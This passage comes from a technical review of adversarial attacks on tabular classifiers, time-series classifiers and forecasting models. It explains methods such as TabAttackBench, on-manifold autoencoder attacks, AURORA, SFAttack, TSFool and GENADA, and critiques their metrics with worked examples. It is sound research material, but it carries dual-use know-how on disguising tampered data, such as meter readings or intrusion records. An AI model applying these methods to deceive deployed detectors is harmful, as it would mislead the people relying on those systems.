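Carlini-Wagner had the lowest L2 distance, deviation and sensitivity, but FGSM and PGD altered fewer columns and made smaller changes to any single column. DeepFool made the largest L2 changes, although it is designed to minimize them.

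The averages include failed attempts as well as successful ones, which favours an attack that stops early. Against a linear support vector classifier on the same data, the Carlini-Wagner attack had an average L2 distance of only 0.0001. But its success rate was 18.2%, slightly below the 19.5% of test records that the model already got wrong, so it had almost no effect. The comparison by He and colleagues left out this combination because it covered only attacks with a success rate of at least 30%.

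Examining the records revealed problems that a distance measure would not single out. When DeepFool was used against a neural network trained on census data, it changed the person's race in 9.95% of 6,513 records, their sex in 5.3% and their marital status in 16.83%. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner did not change these columns, but only because they could not switch a category.

### Success against conspicuousness in TabAttackBench

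For *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, with random noise as a baseline, on eleven datasets. They tested these against logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers, which are networks that learn how strongly columns relate to one another. They also measured an outlier rate, the share of altered rows whose deviation exceeds a statistical cut-off. The table gives the range across the four models for five of the datasets.

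| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| Electricity prices | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |
| Criminal justice (COMPAS) | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| House prices (house_16H) | nearly 100% | 38–74% | 36–65% |
| Software defects (jm1) | 100% | 52–83% | 16–78% |

FGSM, BIM and PGD fooled the models most reliably, but nearly all the rows they altered counted as outliers. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner usually produced fewer outliers, though Carlini-Wagner sometimes did little better than noise at fooling the model. On the breast cancer data, however, even these two attacks had outlier rates of 67% to 93%.

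The benchmark describes deviation as a distance from the dataset, but its formula again measures the distance from the original row. If the software follows the formula, the outlier rates count rows that were changed a lot, including any that became more typical of the dataset.

The budgets also affect the comparison. According to the paper, FGSM, BIM and PGD all had a budget of 0.3 when the researchers measured conspicuousness, but that can't be true of every result. The Adult data have 105 columns after encoding, so a budget of 0.3 per column allows an L2 distance of at most 0.3 × √105 = 3.07. The reported distance for PGD against the neural network is 4.42. An appendix lists a separate budget for each case, including a budget of 1 for that attack, which would allow a distance of 4.42.

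Different perturbation budgets probably explain some of the differences that the paper attributes to the attacks or models. On the breast cancer data, PGD's changes to one transformer's inputs were six times as large as BIM's, and the paper suggests that PGD's search can make distances grow very large. But the appendix lists a budget of 1 for PGD in that case and 0.1 for BIM. On the house-price data, the distances and budgets for two of the models are both about three times those for the other two.

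Failed attempts can also make distance scores misleading. On phoneme, a speech-sound dataset, the paper credits Carlini-Wagner with exceptional proximity because its average distance from the original rows was zero when it attacked logistic regression. But the attack altered 0% of the columns, which means it returned the rows unchanged.

To compare the attacks, He and colleagues combined the four measures into an imperceptibility score. They rescaled each measure x to ln(1 + x) and took the harmonic mean. Lower scores mean less conspicuous changes. They classed an attack as effective if its success rate was above 65.9%, the highest rate for random noise, and as imperceptible if its score was below 0.181, the lowest score for noise. Most of DeepFool's results met both standards. Carlini-Wagner's results were mostly imperceptible, but many were ineffective. FGSM, BIM and PGD were effective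 but perceptible.

A harmonic mean is a poor choice when low scores are good, because one very low value can keep the mean low even when the other three are high. On Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, every row that FGSM altered was an outlier, but its L2 distance was at most 0.25 and its sensitivity at most 0.03. Even if FGSM altered every column, its harmonic mean would be only about 0.10. An attack that altered 22% of the columns, made 22% of the rows outliers and scored 0.22 on the other two measures would get 0.22. By this measure, it would be about twice as conspicuous as FGSM, even though FGSM made every row an outlier.

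### Letting related columns move together

An attack can also try to stay within the patterns of genuine data from the start. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) does this with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder learns to restore the row from that code. Training rewards accurate restoration and pulls the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution, so that similar codes give similar rows.

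The attack encodes the original row as z, adds a small change δ to the code and decodes the result:

x′ = decode(z + δ)

It chooses δ by solving

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + λ · max(s(correct) − s(other), 0)

Here s(correct) is the target model's score for the correct answer on x′, and s(other) is its highest score for any other answer. The second term is zero once a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. This is the Carlini-Wagner approach, applied to the code instead of the row.

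Suppose the code is a single number z, which decodes to an income of 30,000 + 10,000z euros and a loan of 6,000 + 2,000z euros. Moving z from 0 to 0.5 raises the income to €35,000 and the loan to €7,000. The attack can't raise one without the other, which preserves their usual relationship. The decoder also picks one option for every categorical column, which rules out mixtures such as (0.7, 0.3, 0.3). But the method doesn't guarantee that columns meant to stay fixed will do so, or that exact formulas will hold.

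He and colleagues introduced the In-Distribution Success Rate to score such attacks:

In-Distribution Success Rate = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

An altered row counts as an outlier if the Mahalanobis distance between its latent code and the centre of the training data's codes is too large. Unlike the earlier deviation formula, this distance measures how unusual the altered row is. The table compares the percentages for the autoencoder attack and ordinary PGD against a neural network. "In-dist." stands for In-Distribution Success Rate.

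| Dataset | PGD success | PGD outliers | PGD in-dist. | Autoencoder success | Autoencoder outliers | Autoencoder in-dist. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
| Phishing | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 17.8 | 80.6 |
| German Credit | 89.5 | 21.3 | 70.4 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Electricity | 62.6 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 77.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 85.4 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 85.8 |
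| Forest cover | 95.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 56.7 |

The autoencoder attack had a higher rate than PGD on five of the six datasets. The gap was largest on the phishing and forest data, where every row that PGD altered was an outlier. On the electricity and digit data, PGD produced almost no outliers, so the autoencoder attack had the higher rate only because it fooled the model more often.

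The new method didn't always outperform other attacks that use an autoencoder. DeltaZ, an attack from image research that multiplies the latent code instead of adding to it, scored 50.0% on Adult against the same neural network, while the new method scored 42.6%. Against a transformer, DeltaZ scored 3.8% and the new method 26.4%.

The comparison with ordinary attacks is also narrow. FGSM and PGD were the only attacks that altered the rows directly, and both had a large budget of 0.5. The comparison left out DeepFool and the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, which produced fewer outliers in *TabAttackBench*. It may also favour the new attack, because the autoencoder that generates that attack's rows also supplies the codes used to judge them.

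The In-Distribution Success Rate multiplies the share of altered rows that fool the model by the share that aren't outliers, which can differ from the share that do both. Suppose an attack alters 100 rows, fools the model with 50 of them and produces 50 outliers. The formula gives 25%, but the true share is zero if the successful rows are the outliers, and 50% if none of them is. A failed attempt that barely moves the code will often count as in-distribution, so the product can make an attack look better than it is.

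The paper's outlier cut-off may also be too high. The standard test compares a Mahalanobis distance with the square root of a chi-squared value, which is 5.1 for the 16-number codes of the Adult data. The paper's formula omits the square root and gives a cut-off of 26.3. If the software does the same, a code has to be extremely unusual to count as an outlier.

The method depends on how well the autoencoder restores a row. In the one-number example, an applicant with an income of €30,000 and a loan of €9,000 doesn't fit the line the decoder has learned. Encoding and decoding would change the income, the loan or both before the attack alters anything.

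The German Credit dataset has only 1,000 rows, too few to train the autoencoder well. The decoder restored about 74% of its categorical values correctly, compared with more than 95% on the other datasets with categorical columns. German Credit has 11 such columns, so a typical row had about three wrong values before the attack began. The attack then fooled the neural network only 9.4% of the time.

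Its outlier rate on that dataset was nevertheless 0%. The test checks the latent code, not the decoded row, so a badly restored row can pass if its code is ordinary. Someone who had the original application would easily notice three unexplained changes.

### Discounting implausible rows

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* introduced AURORA in 2026, a tool that corrects a model's robustness score for how much the altered rows stand out. An attack that succeeds only with implausible rows should count for less, so AURORA reduces the attack's success rate according to how far the attack moved the rows.

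The distance D combines the Euclidean (L2) distance for numerical columns, after scaling, with a count of the changed zeros and ones for categorical columns. Switching from one category to another changes two of these entries, because one turns off and another turns on. AURORA compares D with a threshold:

T = 2C + Σⱼ |median(Xⱼ)|

C is the number of categorical columns and Xⱼ is the set of genuine values in numerical column j. If D is above the threshold, each invalid entry, such as a category with two active values, adds a penalty of T/10 times the number of categorical columns. With x as the amount by which D exceeds T, the attack's success rate is then multiplied by

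- 1, if D does not exceed T
- 1 − 0.9x/T, if x is between 0 and T
- T / (20(x − T/2)), if x is greater than T

The multiplier falls steadily to 0.1 when D is twice the threshold and then shrinks towards zero.

AURORA's developers tested it on a tree-based intrusion detector that used two numerical columns and two categorical ones. They attacked 1,000 network records. An unconstrained HopSkipJump attack changed the model's answer on 81.8% of them, with a distance of 147.22 and a threshold of 4.03. The excess x is 143.19, so the multiplier is

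4.03 / (20 × (143.19 − 2.015)) = 0.0014

and the 81.8% becomes 0.12%. A version of the attack that produced valid categories changed 42.9% of the answers at a distance of 4.0, and AURORA left that figure as it was. A2PM did best, with 89.2% at a distance of 2.05.

These calculations are consistent with a single multiplier for each attack, based on the median distance across its rows. If AURORA works this way, nearly half of an attack's rows could be extremely implausible without reducing its success rate. Under this formula, the adjustment can only lower a rate, but the published rate for the constrained Boundary Attack rose from 9.4% to 10.2%.

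The overall robustness score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the adjusted success rate of targeted attacks, the adjusted share of changed answers, and the relative loss of accuracy. In the worst case, using A2PM's results, this gives

100 − (84.5 + 89.2 + 88.6) / 3 = 13

which AURORA labels "not robust". Averaged over all the constrained attacks, the score is 65, or "robust". With the unconstrained attacks, the same model gets 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. The developers warn that a user who tests a model with unsuitable attacks may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

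Even the score of 73 depends on invalid rows. AURORA adjusts two of the percentages behind the score, and both are below 0.2% after adjustment, but it doesn't adjust the loss of accuracy, which is 81.1%. Almost all of the 27 points that the model loses therefore come from rows that AURORA discounts in the other two percentages.

The threshold is a weaker guide to plausibility than it appears from its formula. In the intrusion test, the two categorical columns contribute 4 of the threshold's 4.03 and the numerical columns only 0.03, so an attack can change both categories in every record without any discount. The distance also doesn't penalise impossible combinations, such as a UDP connection in the "reset" state, which only TCP connections have. If the numerical columns run from 0 to 1, both could also go from their lowest value to their highest, a distance of 1.41, and stay well below the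 threshold.

A column's median is also the wrong quantity to use, because it gives the middle of the genuine values, while plausibility depends on how widely they vary. Suppose a table's only column is loan duration, with genuine values of 12, 24 and 36 months, and an attack changes a loan from 24 months to 36.

| Scale | Threshold | Distance | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 24 | 12 | 1 |
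| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Standard deviations from the average | 0 | 1.22 | 0 |

The attack gets full credit on two of the scales and none on the third, even though the loan and the change to it are the same. AURORA's developers don't state which scaling they use. A threshold based on each column's spread, such as the range of its middle half, would avoid the problem, because rescaling would change the threshold and the distance by the same factor.

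## Generating altered time series that mislead classifiers

A time-series classifier gives a whole series one label, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a heartbeat, whereas a forecasting model predicts the next values. A series has no categorical values and usually no formulas linking its readings, so attacks on classifiers can use methods from image research almost unchanged. The attacker's main difficulty is making the change hard to notice on a plot.

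Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) reported the first large test in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. They trained a residual network (ResNet), a design borrowed from image recognition, on each of 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection for comparing classifiers. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and BIM, changing each reading by at most 0.1. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.9%. In one example, a small change to the light spectrum of some coffee made the network label Robusta beans as Arabica, which sells for more.

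Short series were harder to attack because, as with loan forms, the attacker has fewer values to change. ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 readings, was the second most resistant dataset.

In the same year, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, trained a neural network to make the changes. Their adversarial transformation network takes a series x and outputs an altered version g(x). Training minimises

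β · distance(g(x), x) + distance(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

The first part keeps the altered series close to the original. In the second, r takes the model's class probabilities for the original series and raises the attacker's chosen class t above the others, which pushes the model's prediction for g(x) towards that class. The constant β balances the two parts.

The network also receives the gradient for each series it alters, but not every classifier can supply one. One target labels a series by finding the most similar training series after stretching the time axis to align the two, so the attack uses a surrogate neural network for it. Karim and colleagues report that their targets were susceptible on all 42 UCR datasets they tried, though this doesn't mean that most attempts succeeded. Later researchers have kept both approaches, gradient steps and trained generators, and have mostly tried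 to make the alterations less visible or the attacks faster.

### Why a sign step shows on a plot

FGSM moves every reading up or down by the same amount, ε. Consecutive readings that move in the same direction shift as a block, while the gap between neighbours that move in opposite directions changes by 2ε. The perturbation looks like a square wave when the blocks are long and like a sawtooth when the direction changes rapidly.

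Take an invented trace of ten readings from a faulty pump, and an invented model that computes

score = 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + x₄ − x₅ + x₆ − 0.1(x₇ + x₈ + x₉ + x₁₀) − 0.82

and labels the pump healthy if the score is above zero. The original trace scores −0.28, so the model correctly labels the pump faulty. An FGSM step of 0.1 raises each reading with a positive weight and lowers the rest.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
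|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Change | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Altered | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The score is now +0.09, so the model labels the pump healthy. Both ends of the trace slope as they did before, but the rounded top has become a zigzag of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, which anyone would see on a chart. A budget of 0.07 would make the zigzag smaller, but the score would only reach −0.02 and the attack would fail.

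BIM has the same problem. Its small steps can change a reading by any amount up to ε, but the clipping often produces a sawtooth between −ε and +ε. Such patterns are harder to see in photographs, because a changed pixel has neighbours in two dimensions. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* that changing one reading in a series is more like changing a whole row or column of pixels.

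### Penalising jumps between neighbours

One remedy is to make jumps costly. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Smooth Gradient Method, and the same group tested it on the UCR archive's 128 datasets in *Time series adversarial attacks* (2023). For a perturbation r, it solves

minimise −μ · D(f(x), f(x + r)) + α‖r‖₂ + λ Σᵢ |rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

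D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's class probabilities have moved. The first term therefore rewards a changed prediction, the second keeps the perturbation small, and the third penalizes jumps in the perturbation between neighbouring time steps. In the FGSM step on the pump trace, the perturbation changes sign three times, jumping by 0.2 each time, so the third term is 0.6λ.

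To compare results, the group also defined a measure of roughness for a series of length T:

s(x) = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σₜ (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)²

The part in brackets is zero wherever three readings lie on a straight line. The original pump trace has a roughness of 0.004, and the FGSM version has 0.049.

The smooth attack fooled InceptionTime, an ensemble of five convolutional networks, about as often as BIM did across the archive, usually with a smaller L2 distance. It also did slightly better than Carlini-Wagner, but that comparison may be unfair because Pialla and colleagues fixed Carlini-Wagner's constant c at 1 instead of searching for a good value.

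Penalizing jumps lowered the attack's success rate on almost every dataset, probably because spikes are an efficient way to fool these networks. For example, raising all ten of the pump model's readings by 0.32 also gets a "healthy" label and adds no jumps, but the largest change is more than three times that of the FGSM step.

The penalty is also the same for a sudden jump as for a gradual rise of equal size. If the change rises from 0 to 0.2, the third term is 0.2λ whether the rise happens between two consecutive readings or takes ten. The method can therefore produce flat blocks with a few sharp edges, the square-wave pattern that other researchers were trying to avoid.

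### Short segments and fast oscillations

Gu and colleagues, who designed SFAttack, take almost the opposite view of what people see. They argue that slow changes, such as a shift in level, are more visible than fast oscillations, and that a change to the whole series is more visible than a change to part of it.

The attack first finds a shapelet for each class, a stretch of the series that helps to separate that class from the others. To assess a candidate stretch, the software measures how closely each series in the dataset matches it anywhere along its length, then splits the dataset into close and distant matches. The best candidate is the one whose split separates the classes most cleanly. The software then divides the gradient into the part inside the shapelet, ∇L(s), and the part outside it, ∇L(rest), and combines them:

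p = ∇L(s) / ‖∇L(s)‖₂ + 0.1 · ∇L(rest) / ‖∇L(rest)‖₂

This method uses the gradient's magnitude as well as its sign, so readings that have little effect on the model change little. The rest of the series still changes, but at a tenth of the strength.

SFAttack then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the perturbation as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. It deletes the slowest quarter of these waves, rebuilds the perturbation from the rest and rescales it to its previous L2 norm. It does this over ten iterations. Because the deleted waves run the full length of the series, removing them puts small changes back outside the shapelet.

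The tests covered heart traces (ECG), hand gestures (UWave) and speech sounds (Phoneme). These are the results against InceptionTime, compared with PGD:

| Dataset | PGD success | SFAttack success | PGD L2 | SFAttack L2 | PGD low-frequency part | SFAttack low-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 84.1% | 82.6% | 14.8 | 13.3 | 5.81 | 2.41 |
| UWave | 76.2% | 75.4% | 17.8 | 13.6 | 6.05 | 2.86 |
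| Phoneme | 87.1% | 89.5% | 5.7 | 4.7 | 1.32 | 0.62 |

Across three models and three datasets, SFAttack had the highest success rate of seven attacks in six of nine cases and the smallest L2 distance in all nine. Gu and colleagues report that it reduced perturbation size by about 17.4% overall. They seem to have compared SFAttack with the smallest baseline perturbation in each case, since its total distance is 17.3% lower than the total for those baselines.

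The sizes themselves are hard to interpret. The stated budget is an L2 distance of 0.25, yet every reported distance is above 4.5. They may be totals over many series, or the software may have applied the budget in some other way. (One formula also contradicts the text. It is supposed to select the most similar series from another class, but it minimises cosine similarity, which selects the least similar one.)

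The segments are also longer than "short" suggests, because the experiments set the shapelet length ratio to 0.5, apparently half the series. When Gu and colleagues replaced the ECG shapelets with random segments of the same length, the success rate fell only from 82.6% to 81.9%, while the L2 distance rose from 13.25 to 15.28. So choosing the right segment mainly made the perturbation smaller. Without the frequency filter, the low-frequency part rose from 2.41 to 5.39.

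Smoothing and frequency filtering change the attack in opposite ways, as the pump trace shows. The classifier labels the trace "healthy" after each change below. The low-frequency share is the fraction of the change's squared L2 norm in the slowest three of the ten waves.

| Change to the pump trace | Largest change | L2 | Sum of jumps | Roughness of trace | Low-frequency share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
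| FGSM step on all readings | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.049 | 67% |
| Same step on readings 4 to 6 only | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.047 | 6% |
| Every reading raised by 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.004 | 100% |

By SFAttack's standards, the change to three readings is by far the best of these perturbations. It nearly halves the L2 distance and has almost no slow component, but it leaves the trace about as jagged as FGSM does. The level shift has no jumps, and SFAttack's filter would remove it entirely.

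Whether a person would notice the fast oscillations or the level shift probably depends on the original series. Fast oscillations could be hard to see in a noisy trace from a vibrating machine, but they would stand out on a smooth heartbeat trace. A level shift might go unnoticed unless the viewer knows the trace's normal level. Neither group's results settle this, since Gu and colleagues measured visibility only by distances and Pialla and colleagues illustrated it with example plots.

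### Hiding inside the original class

Making the smallest possible change isn't always the best way to hide it. A series that already lies near the edge of its class may look odd after a tiny change, while one near the middle can change more and still look typical. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, therefore score an altered series by its position among the genuine ones. If the series comes from class i and the model now assigns it to class j, its Camouflage Coefficient is

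C(x′) = (‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

Here mᵢ is the average of all the series in class i, and dᵢ is their average distance from mᵢ. Dividing by dᵢ accounts for some classes varying more than others. A low coefficient means the altered series still lies among the series in its original class. If the coefficient is above 1, the altered series is relatively closer to the class the model wrongly chose, so the new label is not very surprising.

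Suppose an altered series lies 3 units from its own class's average and 4 from the other's, and the typical distance in both classes is 2. Dividing each distance by 2 gives 1.5 and 2, so the coefficient is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Adding a sawtooth with an L2 size of 0.3, at right angles to the directions of both averages, changes the distances to 3.015 and 4.011 and raises the coefficient only to 0.752. Because the coefficient measures whether a series belongs with its class overall, it can easily miss a jagged patch that a viewer would spot.

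TSFool, the attack built around this coefficient, targets recurrent neural networks, which read a series one value at a time and carry a memory forward. It works as follows:

1. The software builds a simpler model, a kind of automaton, from the network's outputs at each time step. The automaton groups readings by their raw values.
2. It looks for series that the automaton labels correctly and the network doesn't. Such a series resembles its class but already fools the network.
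3. For each one, it finds the most similar series of the same class that the network labels correctly.
4. It moves this series towards the misclassified one and stops just before the network's answer changes.
5. It adds a tiny change to randomly chosen readings to cross the boundary, and repeats this step to produce a batch of altered series.

If a reading is 0.40 in the correctly labelled series and 0.60 in the misclassified one, and the classifier's label changes 30% of the way from the first to the second, the altered reading is about 0.46. The perturbation therefore comes mostly from blending two genuine series, so it avoids the sawtooth pattern of a sign step if both series are smooth.

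Wang and colleagues compared TSFool with nine other attacks on ten UCR datasets. The table gives averages for six of the methods. "Relative size" is the size of the perturbation compared with the range of the data.

| Attack | Success | Relative size | Seconds per series | Camouflage Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.1% | 37.1% | 0.002 | 1.08 |
| PGD | 76.8% | 22.7% | 0.133 | 0.99 |
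| Carlini-Wagner | 69.9% | 5.2% | 3.202 | 0.94 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.0% | 3.0% | 9.040 | 0.88 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.2% | 3.9% | 12.307 | 0.89 |
| TSFool | 87.8% | 4.6% | 0.023 | 0.81 |

TSFool's lead in success rate comes partly from how the attacks are scored. On the ECG200 heart data, the network labels 74% of the original series correctly, and DeepFool, HopSkipJump and a third attack all have a success rate of exactly 74%. As with the German Credit figures, an attack would get this rate by flipping every answer, right or wrong. TSFool alters only series that the network already labels correctly, so its success rate can exceed 74%, and it was 94.3%. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions held when the other attacks used the same selected series.

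The number of independent attempts may also be small. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, TSFool succeeded with all 80 altered series. The counts on this and five other datasets are all multiples of 20, which suggests that TSFool made 20 variants of each original series. If so, the 80 came from only four originals.

TSFool's coefficient was 1.60 on one dataset, so the attack partly failed there by its designers' own standard. The averages probably exclude this result because they are "modified means", which leave out the highest and lowest values.

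TSFool also works only if the network has already made suitable mistakes, and the attacker needs the true labels to find them. With some recurrent networks, the attacker must read the network's internal memory as well as its outputs. An extended version can attack every series. Wang and colleagues also tested the coefficient on 65 volunteers.

### GENADA: a generator trained in advance

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, returned to the idea of a trained generator. Unlike the 2019 transformation network, theirs doesn't need a gradient for each new series. The attacker trains a generator G once against a target model f whose weights stay fixed, and G then produces a perturbation in a single forward pass. During training, the perturbation is

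δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no reading can move by more than ε. Training adjusts the generator's weights θ to solve

minimise over θ: L(f(x + ε · tanh(G(x))), ¬y)

where ¬y is the opposite of the correct label. This works only for two-class problems, the only kind in the experiments. An iterative version applies the generator up to 20 times, moving each reading by ε/T at each of T steps. To save memory, its training sends gradients through only the last few steps.

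The datasets were PowerCons (180 training series of 144 readings each), GunPoint (50 training series of 150 readings each) and Strawberry (613 training series of 235 readings each). The table shows the percentage of test series on which each attack changed the model's answer. LSTM is a recurrent network, PatchTST is a transformer and ResCNN is a convolutional network.

| Dataset | Target model | FGSM | BIM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
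|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
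| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

GENADA is usually stronger than FGSM and weaker than BIM. Averaged over the nine cases, BIM changed 80% of answers, GENADA 71% and its iterative version 74%. This comparison favors the generators, because each of their figures is the best result among several generator designs. BIM's average also includes its 11.3% against the LSTM on PowerCons, which looks like a failed run because a single FGSM step changed three times as many answers.

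The argument for GENADA is therefore speed. BIM needed ten rounds of gradient computation for each series, while a trained generator needs none. Baronov and colleagues report that their two versions were the fastest, but they show the times only as points on a plot, so the size of the gain is unclear. The times also exclude training, which took up to 200 passes through the data. An attacker with only a few series to alter might finish sooner with BIM.

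They describe their setting as black-box, but that applies only after training. During training, every generator update passes a gradient back through the target model, as they acknowledge later in the paper. They also found that a generator can work when its design differs from the target's, but training it still requires those gradients.

A theorem in the paper limits how far the trained generator can fall short of the best possible attack, as measured by the loss:

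average shortfall ≤ (K/2)η² + g²/(2μ)

K limits how fast the loss's gradient can change, η is how far the best available generator may be from the ideal perturbation, g is the gradient remaining at the end of training, and μ is a constant from an assumption about the training process.

The bound fails on the pump model. If the score is the loss, its gradient is constant, so K is zero. Once training is complete, g is also zero, and the formula gives a maximum shortfall of zero. But a generator that could do everything except raise the fourth reading would fall short by 0.1. The proof puts an upper limit on the generator's loss where it needs a lower limit.

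### GENADA's visible edges and the distilled version

After training, GENADA replaces tanh with the sign function to make the attack stronger:

δ = ε · sign(G(x))

In the single-step version, every reading moves by the full budget, as in FGSM. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the generator outputs 0.05 for some reading because changing it hardly helps. That reading moves by 0.015 during training but by 0.3 in the attack, which is 20 times as far.

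The experiments used perturbation budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data, three to four times the 0.1 used in the 2019 tests. Where the perturbation changes direction between two neighbouring readings, the gap between them changes by 0.6 to 0.8. The iterative version can change readings less, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel. With five steps and a budget of 0.3, a reading can end up 0.06, 0.18 or 0.3 away from its original value.

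Baronov and colleagues found that GENADA's alterations sometimes looked smoother than BIM's and were sometimes easier to see. They suggest that training the generator against a discriminator could improve this.

Their distilled version needs the target's gradients for a shorter time. BIM first attacks every training series, and the software stores the resulting perturbations. A generator, the "student", then learns to reproduce them by solving

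minimise the average of ‖δ_student − δ_BIM‖₂² + α‖δ_student‖₂²

The second term favours small changes. Training the student requires no further access to the target model, and the student can then alter series that BIM never attacked. The student keeps its tanh function after training because a sign function couldn't reproduce the BIM perturbations that fall between −ε and +ε. It can therefore leave a reading that barely matters almost unchanged.

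The distilled version depends on having enough examples. On Strawberry, the largest dataset, the best students changed the model's answers nearly as often as BIM did, and one generator design beat BIM on two of the three target models. On GunPoint, which has only 50 training series, the best students achieved most of BIM's success rate, but weaker designs fell well short of it. Baronov and colleagues propose that a query attack could supply the stored perturbations instead of BIM, so the attacker would never need the target's gradients, but their experiments used only BIM.

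## Altering the inputs of forecasting models

A forecasting model takes the most recent values of a series and predicts the next ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from the past four days. Its output is one or more numbers, so an attack has no class label to change, and every forecast has some error even without an attack. Researchers therefore report how much an attack increases the error, usually the mean absolute error (MAE) or the mean squared error (MSE), instead of an attack success rate.

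### Enlarging, biasing and steering a forecast

An attacker who simply wants bad forecasts can keep the earlier objective, maximising the loss L(f(x + δ), y) within the budget, with y now standing for the true future values. One who profits when forecasts are too high, or too low, needs a direction s, which is +1 for up and −1 for down:

maximise s · f(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

And one who has a particular forecast y′ in mind solves

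minimise ‖f(x + δ) − y′‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Take an invented model that predicts the next hour's demand from the last three:

forecast = 0.3 × oldest − 0.5 × middle + 1.2 × latest

The readings are 50, 52 and 54 megawatts, the true next value is 55, and the attacker can change each reading by at most 1.

| Aim | Oldest | Middle | Latest | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.8 | 1.2 |
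| Enlarge the error | −1 | +1 | −1 | 51.8 | 3.2 |
| Push the forecast up | +1 | −1 | +1 | 55.8 | 0.8 |
| Steer it to 54.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 54.8 | 0.2 |

Raising the forecast makes it more accurate, because the model's original forecast was too low. The attacker usually can't know this, since the true value, y, lies in the future. A common substitute for y is the model's own forecast on the unaltered input, here 53.8. Both 51.8 and 55.8 are 2 away from it, so an attack that maximises this distance may well improve the forecast. The substitution also gives FGSM no direction to follow, because the squared distance from the original forecast has a slope of zero at the original input. PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random point near that input.

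For steering, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, build the target from the original forecast ŷ:

y′ₜ = a · ŷₜ + c(t)

A positive value of a stretches or shrinks the forecast, and a negative value flips it. When a = 1, c(t) can add a steady drift to the forecast or shift it at a few chosen hours.

### One reading, many windows

A forecaster usually runs again whenever a new reading arrives, so its inputs overlap. With windows of three, the third reading is the latest value in the first window, the middle value in the second and the oldest in the third. The model gives each position a different weight, so the best change to that reading depends on the window. These are the changes that push the invented model's forecasts up:

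| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for window 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Change for window 2 | | +1 | −1 | +1 | |
| Change for window 3 | | | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Gradients added up | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| One shared change | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If the inputs are changed separately for each forecast, each of the three forecasts rises by 2. But the value given for reading 3 would have to be 1 megawatt too high, then 1 too low an hour later, and then too high again. Someone who tampers with a meter can't do that, because the database stores one value for each hour. An attacker who intercepts every input could, but anyone comparing successive inputs would see past readings change.

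Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, published in February, require a single change pₜ for each time t. Their attack, MI-TGAM, solves

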